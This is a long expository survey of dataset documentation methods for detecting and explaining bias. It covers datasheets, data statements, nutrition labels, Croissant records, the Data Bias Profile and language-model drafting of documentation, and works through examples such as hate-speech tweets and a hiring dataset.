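Gebru and colleagues do not present datasheets as a complete solution to bias, partly because creators cannot anticipate every use of their data. The makers of LFW published it to help researchers improve face verification, and they now stress that it cannot show whether a commercial program is ready for release. Yet their website had listed results for commercial systems for years, including a 2014 result from Face++, whose gender classifier later did badly on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*.

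People may still use a dataset in ways its creators foresaw and advised against. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* gives the example of MegaFace, another collection of faces. The licences of 69% of its images prohibited commercial use, but companies obtained the dataset anyway, and its creators had no easy way to enforce the restriction. A datasheet can inform users who want to behave responsibly, but it gives creators no control over other users.

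Missing demographic labels are a more basic obstacle. Checking whether a dataset treats groups differently usually requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and creators may lack that information for good reasons, including privacy. If they copied the data from websites, they may have no way to ask. The 2020 revision suggests that group totals can sometimes help. For example, nobody has demographic details for each employee in a well-known collection of emails from the energy company Enron, but there are figures for the company's whole workforce. Those figures could show which groups worked there, but not whose emails make up most of the collection.

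Gebru and colleagues also warn that their questions fit badly with datasets that change. If creators update a dataset only occasionally, they can update its datasheet too. For data that arrive continuously, Gebru and colleagues suggest in the 2020 revision that creators record a rate, such as new examples per second, instead of a total. That rate would not help a lender whose share of farm workers changes from month to month. LFW has the opposite problem, because its makers list known errors in the names but leave them uncorrected and ask users to do the same, so that new results remain comparable with old ones.

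Another of these limits is the need for historical knowledge. Creators of datasets about people may have to work with specialists in fields such as anthropology and sociology, because social, historical and geographical circumstances affect how best to collect data respectfully. Gebru and colleagues recommend this for data collection, but the specialists could also help interpret the data, for example by explaining why a hospital spent less on some patients. A small team with no budget for outside experts would have to rely on what its members already know.

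The last limit is that writing a datasheet takes time, even if it saves creators from answering the same queries repeatedly, and organisations may have to change their routines and incentives to accommodate it. The 2020 revision adds that the answers could expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal trade secrets. This puts the proposal's two aims in tension, because a creator who reflects carefully and finds a serious problem has the most reason not to publish it.

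Gebru and colleagues expect organisations to adapt the questions to their own work, and note that Google released a shorter document called a data card with the Open Images collection. Shorter forms take less work, but an organisation shortening the form could also drop the questions its teams find uncomfortable. The researchers believe the benefits of datasheets outweigh the burden of producing them, but they left it to later studies to test whether datasheets change what developers notice and do.

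## The case for data statements about speakers and annotators

The published datasheet has no question about the background of the people who labelled the data. With language data, that background can determine whether a label is right, because annotators have to understand what someone meant before they can judge it. In 2018, the year the first datasheet draft appeared, Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement, a structured description of a language dataset that focuses on the people whose words it contains, the people who labelled those words, and the setting in which the words were spoken or written.

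Bender and Friedman modeled data statements on practices in medicine and psychology. Under the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, researchers describe who was eligible to take part, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to a particular patient. Bender and Friedman wanted developers to be able to judge in the same way whether a system built on one population's language would work for another's.

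### Why speakers, annotators and settings matter

Bender and Friedman use "speaker" for anyone who produced the language in a dataset, including writers. People from different regions, age groups and social classes choose words and build sentences differently, and people who use a second language carry over habits from their first. Software learns these patterns from its training data. In studies Bender and Friedman cite, speech recognisers and programs that identify parts of speech worked better for people who resembled the speakers in the training data.

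The language can determine which methods work. In research on classifying text messages, information about parts of words did not help in English but was extremely valuable in Chichewa, an African language with complex word forms and variable spelling. A researcher who tested only English might wrongly give up on the method for every language. Yet surveys of conferences in 2009 and 2015 found that 33% to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, and in those papers it always seemed to be English.

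The setting matters because people speak differently to friends, strangers, children and machines. A program trained on edited news stories may do badly on tweets, even if the same people wrote both.

Annotators label text, for example by marking a message as sarcastic or hateful. Those who share a background may share a misunderstanding, and hiring more of them will not correct it. Suppose 90% of the people in an annotation pool would mistake a friendly phrase in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult. If three of them judge each message and the majority decides, the label will be wrong 97% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972). Any two annotators will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the usual check on agreement could make the labels look reliable. A reader who knew that none of the annotators spoke the dialect would have a reason to doubt the labels.

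### The long form and the short form

The long form of a data statement has nine elements. Bender and Friedman tried it on a collection of labels for about 19,000 tweets, which researchers had made to study the automatic detection of hate speech:

| Element | What the writer describes | Entry for the hate-speech tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the makers chose, and why | Tweets containing contentious terms, and posts by some heavy users of those terms |
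| Language variety | A standard code such as en-US, and a description in words | English, including at least American and Australian varieties |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, class, number of speakers, any disordered speech | More than 1,500 accounts; adults, probably mostly white; gender and class unknown |
| Annotator demographic | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, class, relevant training | 1,065 crowdworkers and 16 experts |
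| Speech situation | Time, place, medium, spontaneity, intended audience | Informal, spontaneous tweets from April 2013 to December 2015 |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Racist tweets mainly about Islam; sexist ones often about a television show |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions, for sound or video | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else relevant, such as who chose the texts | Not applicable |
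| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any older datasets it draws on | Not applicable |

Bender and Friedman accept that writers will often lack some of this information, particularly for text from the web, and want them to say so. To protect the privacy of a small group, a writer can give ranges instead of exact figures.

The long form of a data statement belongs in the paper that introduces a dataset and in the documentation of any system built with it. Anyone who later trains or tests a system on the data should include a short form of 60 to 100 words, with a link to the long one. Bender and Friedman want this done even for famous datasets, because researchers should reconsider each time whether the data suit their purpose.

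Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes no more than two or three hours once the writer has the information. They based this estimate on two trial statements. Gathering the information can take much longer, and asking speakers and annotators about themselves may also require approval from an ethics board.

### Whose judgement the hate-speech labels carry

A reader can learn a good deal about the tweets from the search terms. The dataset's makers gathered their first terms from members of feminist Facebook groups, looked through the resulting tweets for more, and added others by intuition. The final list includes slurs and terms such as "victim card", "notallmen" and "MKR", the initials of the Australian cooking programme *My Kitchen Rules*. About 23% of the tweets, or some 4,400, were reactions to that programme.

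A reader can foresee from this that a classifier trained on these tweets may have had few examples of hatred towards groups the search terms did not target. It may also learn to treat the name of a cooking programme as a sign of sexism.

The statement is also unusually detailed about some of the annotators:

| | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,065 | 16 |
| Recruitment | Through CrowdFlower, an online service for small paid tasks | For their understanding of intersectional feminism, which considers how sexism combines with racism and other disadvantages |
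| Gender | Unknown | 13 women, 3 men |
| Age | Unknown | 20 to 40 |
| Ethnicity | Unknown | 11 white European, 2 East Asian, 2 Middle Eastern or Turkish, 1 South Asian |
| Native language | Unknown | Danish for 15, three of whom also had English, Turkish or Arabic; Swedish for 1 |
| Class | Unknown | 5 upper lower, 7 middle, 2 upper middle |

The experts' labels therefore reflect the judgement of fairly young activists, mostly women and mostly Danish, who read American and Australian English. The makers chose them for their attitudes, to test whether a better understanding of hate speech would change the labels. Such annotators may notice sexism that other readers would excuse. Someone who thinks activists see prejudice too readily could use the same facts to discount their labels.

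One of the search terms was a slur for Black people that some Black Americans use among themselves without hostility. None of the experts gave their ethnicity as Black, and only one was a native speaker of English, so they may have marked some harmless tweets by Black Americans as racist. The data statement does not show that they did, but it gives a developer a good reason to have Black Americans check a sample of the labels.

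Readers can infer much less about the crowdworkers, because the makers knew only which countries they lived in, mostly in Europe and the Americas. The statement does not give the share of labels from each group, so readers cannot tell whose judgement the labels mostly reflect. It also omits the number of tweets per account. The average is at most about 13, but the makers deliberately collected posts from heavy users of the terms, so a few people could have written much of the hate speech.

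The data statement also leaves out the people who chose the tweets. Bender and Friedman suggest that writers could describe them under "Other", but they marked that entry as not applicable here. Yet the dataset's makers had picked search terms by intuition, and the claim that most of the speakers were probably white was based partly on their impressions.

The short form, at 71 words, leaves out still more. It mentions the experts' training and that English was a second language for most of them, but not the search terms, the cooking programme, or the experts' gender and ethnicity. A developer who read only the short form would learn that the makers had selected tweets to include a lot of hate speech, but not what kind.

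### Reading a mismatch off the page

A data statement is most useful against emergent bias, which appears when people use a system in a setting its designers did not expect. Bender and Friedman illustrate this with an invented case. An American university hospital builds a system that scans local tweets for signs of infectious disease, and it works well. The hospital releases the software for free, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. Developers adapt it to local tweets, but it misses local health trends and leads doctors to order unnecessary tests.

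After a long investigation, the developers trace the fault to a third-party component that identifies the language of each tweet. Its makers had trained it only on highly edited American and British English. It classified many tweets in other varieties of English as "not English", so the system discarded most of the relevant tweets from Abuja before analysing them.

If every component had come with a data statement, the Nigerian hospital's technical staff could have caught the problem before using the system. They knew how people in Abuja wrote on Twitter, and they would have read that the language identifier had been trained on edited American and British text. They could then have asked the developers to retrain or replace it, without needing a theory of prejudice or knowing why the original makers had chosen that text. A data statement for the disease data alone would not have helped,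 because the fault was in the language identifier, which neither hospital had built.

The comparison would reveal a risk, but to measure it, staff would still have to run the language identifier on a sample of local tweets and count how many it rejected.

Data statements also cover some technical bias, which comes from equipment and design. Bender and Friedman's other trial statement describes 49 video interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda. The interviewers used high-definition equipment, but the offices were not soundproof, so the recordings have some background noise. A developer of speech recognition software could take that noise into account without knowing anything about the speakers.

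### Prejudice that a reader has to infer

Pre-existing bias, which comes from attitudes and institutions older than the system, is harder to find in a data statement. As an example, Bender and Friedman cite Robyn Speer's 2017 report of a review-rating system that marked down Mexican restaurants.

The bias came from the system's word embeddings, not from the reviewers. The embeddings were trained on a much larger body of general web text, where "Mexican" had negative associations, and the system applied those associations to restaurant reviews. A data statement for the reviews alone could have been complete and accurate without revealing this.

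Bender and Friedman argue that knowing where the embeddings came from was key to explaining the low ratings. They add that this also required knowing what prejudices such text might contain. A reader who saw the source described as "general web text" could connect it to the low ratings only if they already knew how people write about Mexican immigrants online.

Someone also had to notice the low ratings by comparing the system's output with reviewers' star ratings. Before that, "general web text" would have been a warning about prejudice against almost every group that people insult online. A developer could hardly have checked for all of these prejudices, and had no particular reason to start with restaurants. In this case, knowing the data's origin helped explain a prejudice that testing had already revealed.

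The section on annotators gives a more direct clue because it identifies the people who made the judgements. If the employer in the hiring example wrote in a data statement that nine of its ten recruiters were men, a reader might suspect that they had marked down good female applicants. The employer would still need other people to judge the applications again, because men can judge women fairly and women can be prejudiced against other women.

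Demographic details are of some use as a guide to annotators' judgement, though an imperfect one. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) cites one study in which annotators' demographics influenced what they found offensive, and another in which their social and political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. It recommends that papers on subjective topics report annotators' political orientation as well as their age, gender and nationality. Bender and Friedman did not suggest reporting political views, but the hate-speech statement describes the experts' attitudes because the makers had chosen the experts on that basis. Those attitudes are probably the most useful information in the statement for interpreting the labels.

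Bender and Friedman do not claim that data statements solve bias. They compare the statements to workplace technology made usable by disabled people, who still need employers to hire them. They also acknowledge that they could not test the benefits in advance, so they relied on invented scenarios like the one about Abuja.

### What practitioners changed

For the second version, Bender, Friedman and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major tried the form with people who make language datasets. In May 2020, 38 practitioners from 16 countries met online for three two-hour sessions, interviewed each other about their data and drafted statements for 29 datasets. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) reports that questions from an outsider effectively drew out the right level of detail.

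The drafts revealed problems with the form. Participants put general introductions into the curation rationale because it came first, so the new version begins with a header and a summary. Participants with translation data needed to describe at least two languages. Others used "recording quality" to report errors in scanned text, unreliable access to a website's data, and broken links. The researchers renamed it "capture quality" and widened it to include such faults.

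Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) expanded the data statement from 9 elements to 15 in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, adding seven and merging two. The additions include limitations, changes made to the raw text, and ethical review. A comparison with datasheets led them to revise five descriptions but not to add any elements.

Following some of the guide's advice could change a dataset as well as document it. Creators who plan the annotator section early can hire annotators whose backgrounds match those of the speakers or, if that isn't possible, write labelling instructions that allow for the difference. The makers of the hate-speech dataset, for example, might have recruited more native speakers of American and Australian English. When people have not described themselves, the guide recommends estimating their characteristics from studies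 of a larger population, such as surveys of Wikipedia's editors, rather than using software that guesses gender from names.

None of the 15 elements is specifically about prejudice, whereas datasheets include a question about unfair treatment. A writer who knew that a body of text demeaned a group could report this under limitations, but the guide's advice there is mostly about obstacles to collecting representative data. The workshop may have contributed to this emphasis, since almost all the participants were language technologists. McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge that the work mainly addressed the needs of dataset creators, and they list the people affected by language systems among the groups whom designers still need to involve.

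McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present a third version of data statements in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They recommend that creators start writing before they collect any data and let communities determine which demographic categories to use. They also replace "speaker" with "language user", which includes people who sign, and add elements on distribution and maintenance, bringing the total to 17 elements.

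Data statements also cover labels that software produces. For these, the writer should describe the people behind the software's own training data as far as possible. A team that labels tweets with a commercial chatbot can rarely do this because the team did not collect the chatbot's training text. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest reporting what the team does know, including the exact model and version, the prompts, and how the team checked the results.

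### The future they imagined and the rules today

In 2018 Bender and Friedman also imagined what might happen if their idea caught on. In their scenario, "Data Statement" is an expected heading in language technology papers by 2022. Funders compare the statements with surveys of the world's languages to find which communities lack data, then pay for new datasets. In 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, proposes a compulsory standard, which it adopts in 2028.

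The standard then does harm. The association rejects papers before review because their data statements are missing or insufficient, and many of these papers come from institutions that are not yet well represented at its conferences. Other researchers stop making new datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. The association responds by offering mentors and considering looser rules. Bender and Friedman concluded that data statements should be in wide use before anyone standardises them.

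The Association for Computational Linguistics adopted a checklist instead of requiring data statements. Its peer-review service introduced the checklist in December 2021, describing it as "intended to inform and educate" (ACL Rolling Review, *Arr Changes December*, 2021). In the current version, authors state whether they documented their data, including the languages and demographic groups it represents. The service's guidance links to data statements as one of four tools authors may find useful, alongside datasheets.

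Authors also state whether they reported the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of their annotators. The guidance on this question cites Bender and Friedman but describes a data statement as covering the "author population" that produced the data. This blurs the distinction between speakers and annotators that Bender and Friedman's proposal depends on.

Authors may answer "no" to either question if they explain why, and that answer is not grounds for rejection. The service rejects papers without review if their authors systematically give neither the relevant section nor a justification, and it may do so if they fill in the checklist incorrectly or misleadingly. Accepting a justified "no" protects researchers who cannot get demographic information, including those whom the imagined standard shut out, but it also lets a paper pass without a data statement.

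Since EMNLP 2025, the association has published the completed checklists with accepted papers. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review gives transparency as the reason and hopes that authors will think harder about answers that others can read.

Authors report how they recruited annotators far more often than how well the annotators knew the language. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the association's conferences and in its journal between 2018 and 2025. For 90.4% of the tasks, authors reported how they recruited annotators, but they reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers selected papers that mentioned human annotation or evaluation in their titles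 or abstracts.

Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist had immediately and substantially improved reporting. They suggest it may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

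## The case for measured and machine-readable documentation

Datasheets and data statements consist mostly of prose, which is hard to compare. A lender choosing among thirty loan datasets would have to read thirty documents, and still could not tell whether one maker's "broadly representative" sample was better than another's "diverse" one. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that datasheets describe data but provide no way to score it. They value the questions in datasheets but think that open-ended answers leave each reader to judge quality alone. They also find yes-or-no checklists inadequate, because a "yes" cannot show that people labelled half of a dataset and a language model labelled the rest.

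Prose also takes time to write. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 500,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, with more than 32,000 added a month in 2025. According to *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026), writing even a mainly technical description by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes each, 32,000 descriptions would take about 10,700 hours of work a month.

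### Nutrition labels and data cards

The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland and four colleagues proposed in 2018, takes its name from the panel on packaged food. Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, describe it as a concise summary of a dataset's origin, quality and possible biases. The label adds numbers to the prose, and Ceccon and colleagues count it among the few documentation schemes that include measurements. They note that it emphasizes correlations between variables as a way to spot odd patterns. In the hospital data, such a check might have shown that Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, if someone had compared those columns. A second version, from 2020, added warnings about particular uses.

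Three Google researchers introduced Data Cards in 2022. A card adds layers, with short answers for readers who want an overview and fuller ones for readers who have to work with the data. Arda and colleagues describe the cards as participatory, meaning that people in different roles help write them. They think, however, that cards and labels share the main weakness of datasheets, because both are still largely prose that software cannot easily reuse.

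### What a Croissant record looks like

The industry consortium MLCommons publishes Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. According to *Croissant* (2024), the format extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites already use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant record gives general facts about the dataset, lists its files, describes how they fit together, and can mark which column is the label or which rows are for testing. It does not normally contain the data itself.

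A shortened record for the hiring file of 800 men and 200 women might look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "applicant-verdicts",
  "distribution": [
    {"@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "applicants.csv",
     "encodingFormat": "text/csv"}],
  "recordSet": [
    {"@type": "cr:RecordSet", "@id": "applicants", "field": [
      {"@id": "applicants/sex", "dataType": "sc:Text"},
      {"@id": "applicants/verdict", "dataType": "sc:Text"}]}],
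  "rai:dataBiases": "Recruiters passed 45% of men and 30% of women."
}
```

A complete record would also need a licence, a web address, a creator and a date, according to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). It could include a checksum for each file, a value that changes if anyone alters the contents. Such a record lets search engines find the dataset and programs load it without special code. Arda and colleagues report that more than 700,000 datasets now have such a record.

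Only the last entry in the example concerns prejudice. It belongs to an extension for "responsible AI", and MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines 20 such fields. Five of them are especially suited to information about bias:

| Field | What creators describe | What it could reveal in the hiring file | Separate field in NeurIPS's 2026 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dataBiases` | Known biases | The gap in verdicts, and any known reason for it | Yes |
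| `dataLimitations` | Gaps in the data and unsuitable uses | The small number of women | Yes |
| `dataSocialImpact` | Possible effects on society | The risk of rejecting suitable women | Yes |
| `annotatorDemographics` | Who labelled the data | That most of the recruiters were men | No |
| `dataAnnotationAnalysis` | How makers turned raw judgements into labels, including disagreement between social groups | That male and female recruiters judged women differently | No |

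The disagreement field may be the most useful of these for detecting prejudice, because it records how people judged, while demographics only suggest how they might have. But all five fields contain free text, so a simple program can check that the bias field is filled in, but not that its content is true. Croissant therefore standardises the description of columns more than the description of prejudice.

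### Who requires these records

The strictest known requirement comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Winata and colleagues trace how its track for dataset papers, which opened in 2021, went from encouraging datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels to requiring a Croissant file in 2025. In May 2026 the track's chairs extended the rule to the responsible-AI fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, argue that standard information about a dataset's origin and limits reduces the risk of misuse and biased results. Under NeurIPS's hosting guidelines, reviewers check for this information, and its absence may be grounds for rejection.

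The required set also includes sensitive information, intended uses, any synthetic data, source datasets and the steps that produced the data. Authors describe their annotators as part of those steps, so they still have to address demographics even though there is no separate demographic field.

Few others go as far. Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, the four repositories that NeurIPS prefers, generate the technical part of the record automatically but leave authors to fill in the responsible-AI fields. FAIR²'s *responsible ai* specification, which reuses those fields, recommends but does not require the one on bias. In 2025, Winata and colleagues found that ICML and ICLR, two other leading machine-learning conferences, required no datasheet or checklist for dataset papers, and they knew of no such rule at the main computer vision conferences.

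NeurIPS's instructions address the complaint about vagueness. Its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for filling in the fields, tells authors to describe the actual distribution of people instead of writing that a dataset "may contain demographic bias". It also asks two good questions about historical prejudice: whether a homogeneous group did the labelling, and how the norms of a single source may have shaped the data.

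The form's general definition of bias is less helpful. It states that "Bias in a dataset does not mean the data is wrong" and that biased data reflect one slice of the world. This describes sampling skew well and also fits an accurate record of unequal schooling, but not a file in which recruiters marked suitable women as unsuitable, because those labels are wrong. The hosting guidelines do name label bias, so an author who reads both documents will have been warned about it.

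### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged datasets to compare the effects of leaving people out with those of biased labels. They want documentation to include measurements, and their Data Bias Profile has three. A developer can calculate all three from the dataset itself, without a cleaner one for comparison.

The first measure is the representation difference, RD. If a dataset of *n* people has *a* members of the advantaged group and *d* members of the disadvantaged one, then

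RD = (*a* − *d*) / *n*

For the hiring file, the RD is (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6. If the employer adds records of 600 women, the RD falls to 0. But if prejudiced recruiters judged the new applicants too, the labels would be no fairer than before. An RD of 0 is also not always the right target. The loan file with 6 farm workers among 600 people has an RD of 0.98 even if farm workers are 1% of the population, and Ceccon and colleagues suggest setting a limit according to the group's share of the population. Like the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the measure also covers only one attribute at a time, so a set of faces could have an RD of 0 for both sex and race and still contain hardly any Black women.

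The second measure, the separation difference or SD, looks for biased labels. A developer trains a model on part of the file and then tests how well it ranks people in the rest. Let MW be the chance that the model gives a man labelled suitable a higher score than a woman labelled unsuitable. WM is the same chance for a suitable woman and an unsuitable man, MM for two men, and WW for two women. Then

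SD = [(MW − WM) + (MM − WW)] / 2

The idea is that if someone wrongly marks some suitable women as unsuitable, women with similar qualifications will have different labels, and women will be harder for the model to rank. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels at random, SD rose in nearly every dataset, while the other two measures stayed almost level. The rise was barely noticeable in the Compas court records.

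SD can also be high when every label is right and nobody judged any woman unfairly. In the version of the hiring example with unequal schooling, 50% of men and 35% of women were suitable, and 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people passed a short test. A model given the test result and other inputs that reveal each applicant's sex will rank applicants in this order: men who passed, women who passed, men who failed, women who failed. A suitable man outranks an unsuitable woman if he passed or if both failed, so MW is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. A suitable woman outranks an unsuitable man only if she passed and he failed, so WM is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The model ranks people equally well within each sex, so MM − WW is 0 and SD is 0.32 / 2 = 0.16.

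The opposite failure is more serious. Suppose the recruiters accept every suitable applicant except graduates of women's colleges, whom they always reject. A model that sees applicants' skills and colleges can learn this rule exactly. It will rank everyone labelled suitable above everyone labelled unsuitable, so all four chances equal 1 and SD is 0. The prejudice goes undetected because the same recruiters labelled both the training and the test records. Ceccon and colleagues warn that the risk of this is high whenever both sets have the same bias. Their test could not show how SD handles consistent prejudice, because they chose at random which labels to flip.

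The third measure, sAUC, is the proxy strength from the deliberate-damage experiment. A second model estimates, from a person's other inputs *x*, a chance *h*(*x*) that the person belongs to the disadvantaged group. If that group is women, then

sAUC = P(*h*(*x*) is higher for a random woman than for a random man)

A high score is a warning about what biased labels could do, but it doesn't mean the labels are biased. The chest X-rays scored the maximum of 1.00 for gender, presumably because men's and women's bodies look different in an X-ray.

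The profile can still help a developer choose a remedy. It showed strong proxies for marital status in the Adult census data and weak proxies for race in Folktables, so Ceccon and colleagues predicted that removing the strongest proxy would help much more in Adult than in Folktables. It did, and the effect in Folktables was barely noticeable. But they offer no thresholds for how much bias is too much, so for now the numbers are useful mainly for comparing datasets. They also acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from an accurate record of differences between groups.

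### Grades for documentation

Winata and colleagues would go further and have reviewers grade dataset papers against DataRubrics, a set of definitions covering ten dimensions:

- where the data came from, who labelled them, and how new they are
- how the makers created the dataset, and what it is for
- the instructions for labelling, and the checks on quality
- the human languages, other symbolic languages and computer code involved

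A grader can give several answers, such as "human" and "machine" for the source of labels. Each answer needs a reason and a reference to the supporting passage so that others can check it. The definitions are precise enough for a language model to apply.

To test the scheme, experts graded 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, and a second expert checked each one. When the team rechecked 100 of their answers with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors were about whether people or models had done the labelling. Winata and colleagues conclude that language models could help reviewers catch such mistakes. But they do not report the model's accuracy on its own, and they saw it make similar mistakes, so the 26% shows that human grading is unreliable but not that automatic grading is better.

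None of the ten dimensions covers unfair treatment. A dataset labelled by prejudiced recruiters would do well on annotators, instructions and quality checks if the recruiters were experienced professionals with written instructions and a colleague who shared their views checked every verdict.

Bahiru and colleagues turn similar judgements into a score. Dataset owners fill in a form, and each answer earns 1, 0 or −1. An average below 0.39 is red and one above 0.79 is green. One of the 11 criteria for data collection is whether the makers identified and documented limitations or biases. A dataset that earned 1 on the other ten and −1 on that one would average 9 / 11, or 0.82, and get a green mark even though its makers had no method for finding bias. A dataset with serious prejudice can also earn a 1 on that criterion if its makers document the problem thoroughly. That is reasonable in a grade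 for documentation, but a buyer could easily think the green mark rates the data itself.

### Documentation written by software

Software already writes the technical part of a Croissant record well. Croissant Baker, a program by Al Attrach and colleagues, reads the files in a folder and works out their structure. It runs on the owner's computer, so a hospital can describe patient records without uploading them. On 55 biomedical datasets whose makers had written their own records, it recovered all 819 column names and the right data type for 798 of them (97.4%). It took about half a minute at most, even on a hospital database of 886 million rows. For the responsible-AI fields, though, it only copies what the user supplies, because a column of recruiters' verdicts doesn't include the reasons for them.

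Those reasons may appear in the paper that introduced the dataset, and language models can search for them there. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on 88 papers and compared their answers with records that people had checked. Each system filled in 30 fields, 20 of them on responsible AI. In those 20 fields, an answer scored 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly correct, and 0 if it was wrong or if the system invented information missing from the paper.

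The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, averaged 0.709 over all 30 fields. Splitting the work among several steps or agents made the results worse. Its scores varied widely from field to field:

| Field | Score |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0.98 |
| How the makers collected the data | 0.94 |
| Limitations | 0.87 |
| Annotators' demographics | 0.73 |
| Social impact | 0.70 |
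| Biases | 0.66 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 0.53 |

The 0.66 score for bias includes partial credit, so it does not mean that 66% of the answers were right. The scores may also be slightly generous. Another language model marked these fields, and it agreed with human markers on 71.5% of a sample that included many hard cases. It was more lenient in 45 of the 57 disagreements. Newer models may well do better.

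The low price of these drafts is a strong argument for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 13 cents a paper, so drafts for 32,000 datasets would cost roughly $4,000. But Arda and colleagues advise against publishing them unchecked, because they found that models tended to fill in fields that a paper had left blank. This is a particular problem for bias and social impact, where the draft then attributes to the dataset's makers something they never wrote. Arda and colleagues want authors to approve any answer in a field where human readers often disagree.

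More accurate models would eliminate such inventions, but their drafts would still contain only what the dataset's makers had written. If the employer's paper described the recruiters as experienced and did not mention how they treated women, even a fully accurate draft would omit that treatment.

### What a draft or a number can leave out

Gebru and colleagues rejected automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to think while they wrote. Winata and colleagues accept that this was the original purpose, but argue that conferences now receive too many papers, and have too many inexperienced reviewers, to manage without automatic help. The two positions partly concern different people, dataset creators and reviewers. A creator who accepts a machine's draft may skip the thinking, but a reviewer can use a machine's summary without interfering with anyone's reflection.

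Human review of the draft may not restore it. In the main CroissantMiner study, people checked drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ten of the papers, Arda and colleagues repeated the process with drafts by GPT-5.4 and used the newly approved answers as the standard. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. So what the checkers approved depended heavily on which draft they saw. Some of this may be harmless, since two different summaries can both be acceptable. But dataset creators, like the checkers, would be reviewing a draft, and they might approve a sensible paragraph about bias without asking what was missing from it.

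The NeurIPS form avoids this problem by giving authors questions and an empty box. Authors have to do the reflection themselves, but this also leaves them with most of the effort. Without a draft, the field may simply stay blank for most datasets on Hugging Face, and a creator who corrects a poor draft has at least considered the subject.

A dataset's history can also be missing from its measurements. As in the hiring example, prejudiced recruiters and unequal schooling can produce identical datasets, which would have identical Data Bias Profiles. Prose can be just as uninformative, but it lets someone who knows about the schools describe them. The profile's three measures have no room for such an explanation. Croissant's bias field has room for both, so an employer could report an SD of 0.16 there and explain what it knows about the cause.

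## The case for selective collection and outside audits

The employer in the hiring example would write its own datasheet, data statement and Croissant record, usually after its recruiters had judged all 1,000 applicants. It would have little reason to look for evidence against those recruiters. Critics of self-description want dataset makers to choose their material under a stated policy before collecting it, and people with no stake in the dataset to examine it afterwards.

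### Archives as a model

In *Lessons from Archives* (2019), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru compare machine learning with archives, which have a much longer history of collecting records about people. An archive has a mission statement that sets out what it collects. When someone offers it papers, archivists appraise them, deciding in stages whether they are worth keeping and fit the mission. Jo and Gebru call this approach interventionist and contrast it with the laissez-faire habits of machine learning, where developers tend to take whatever is easy to get. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on datasets, quotes a data scientist as saying, "if it is available to us, we ingest it."

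Jo and Gebru's case study is WebText, the collection on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2. OpenAI gathered web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. This rule left the selection to Reddit's users, who were not trying to build a balanced record. An archive would have had to state whose writing it wanted, and critics could then have compared that statement with the archive's contents.

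Suppose a university wants to build a collection of American writing about work in the twentieth century. Using an archive's methods, staff would list the occupations and regions to cover, compare the list with what they had, and notice that farm workers were missing. They could then interview retired farm workers and record their accounts instead of relying on a web crawl to find such accounts. Staff who knew the period would also recognise the slanders of Asian people in books from 1910, and could look for what Asian Americans wrote about themselves.

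The comparison between archives and training data is weaker once training begins. Archivists keep one creator's records together because a record makes sense only in the context that produced it, so a historian who opens a folder from 1910 knows whose papers they are. Training mixes passages from different sources together, and it penalises a model for failing to predict a slander just as it does for failing to predict a rebuttal. Archives also keep offensive papers on purpose, since historians need them as evidence. A developer who used archivists' methods would still have to decide which of the collected material to train on.

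Selective collection can also mean leaving out people who don't want to be included. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that attempts to balance datasets have raised questions about unethical data gathering. The paper cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what inclusion means for people if it makes them easier to identify in an unjust society. A group that the police already watch closely may not want its members' faces added to a dataset.

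### Corpora too large to describe

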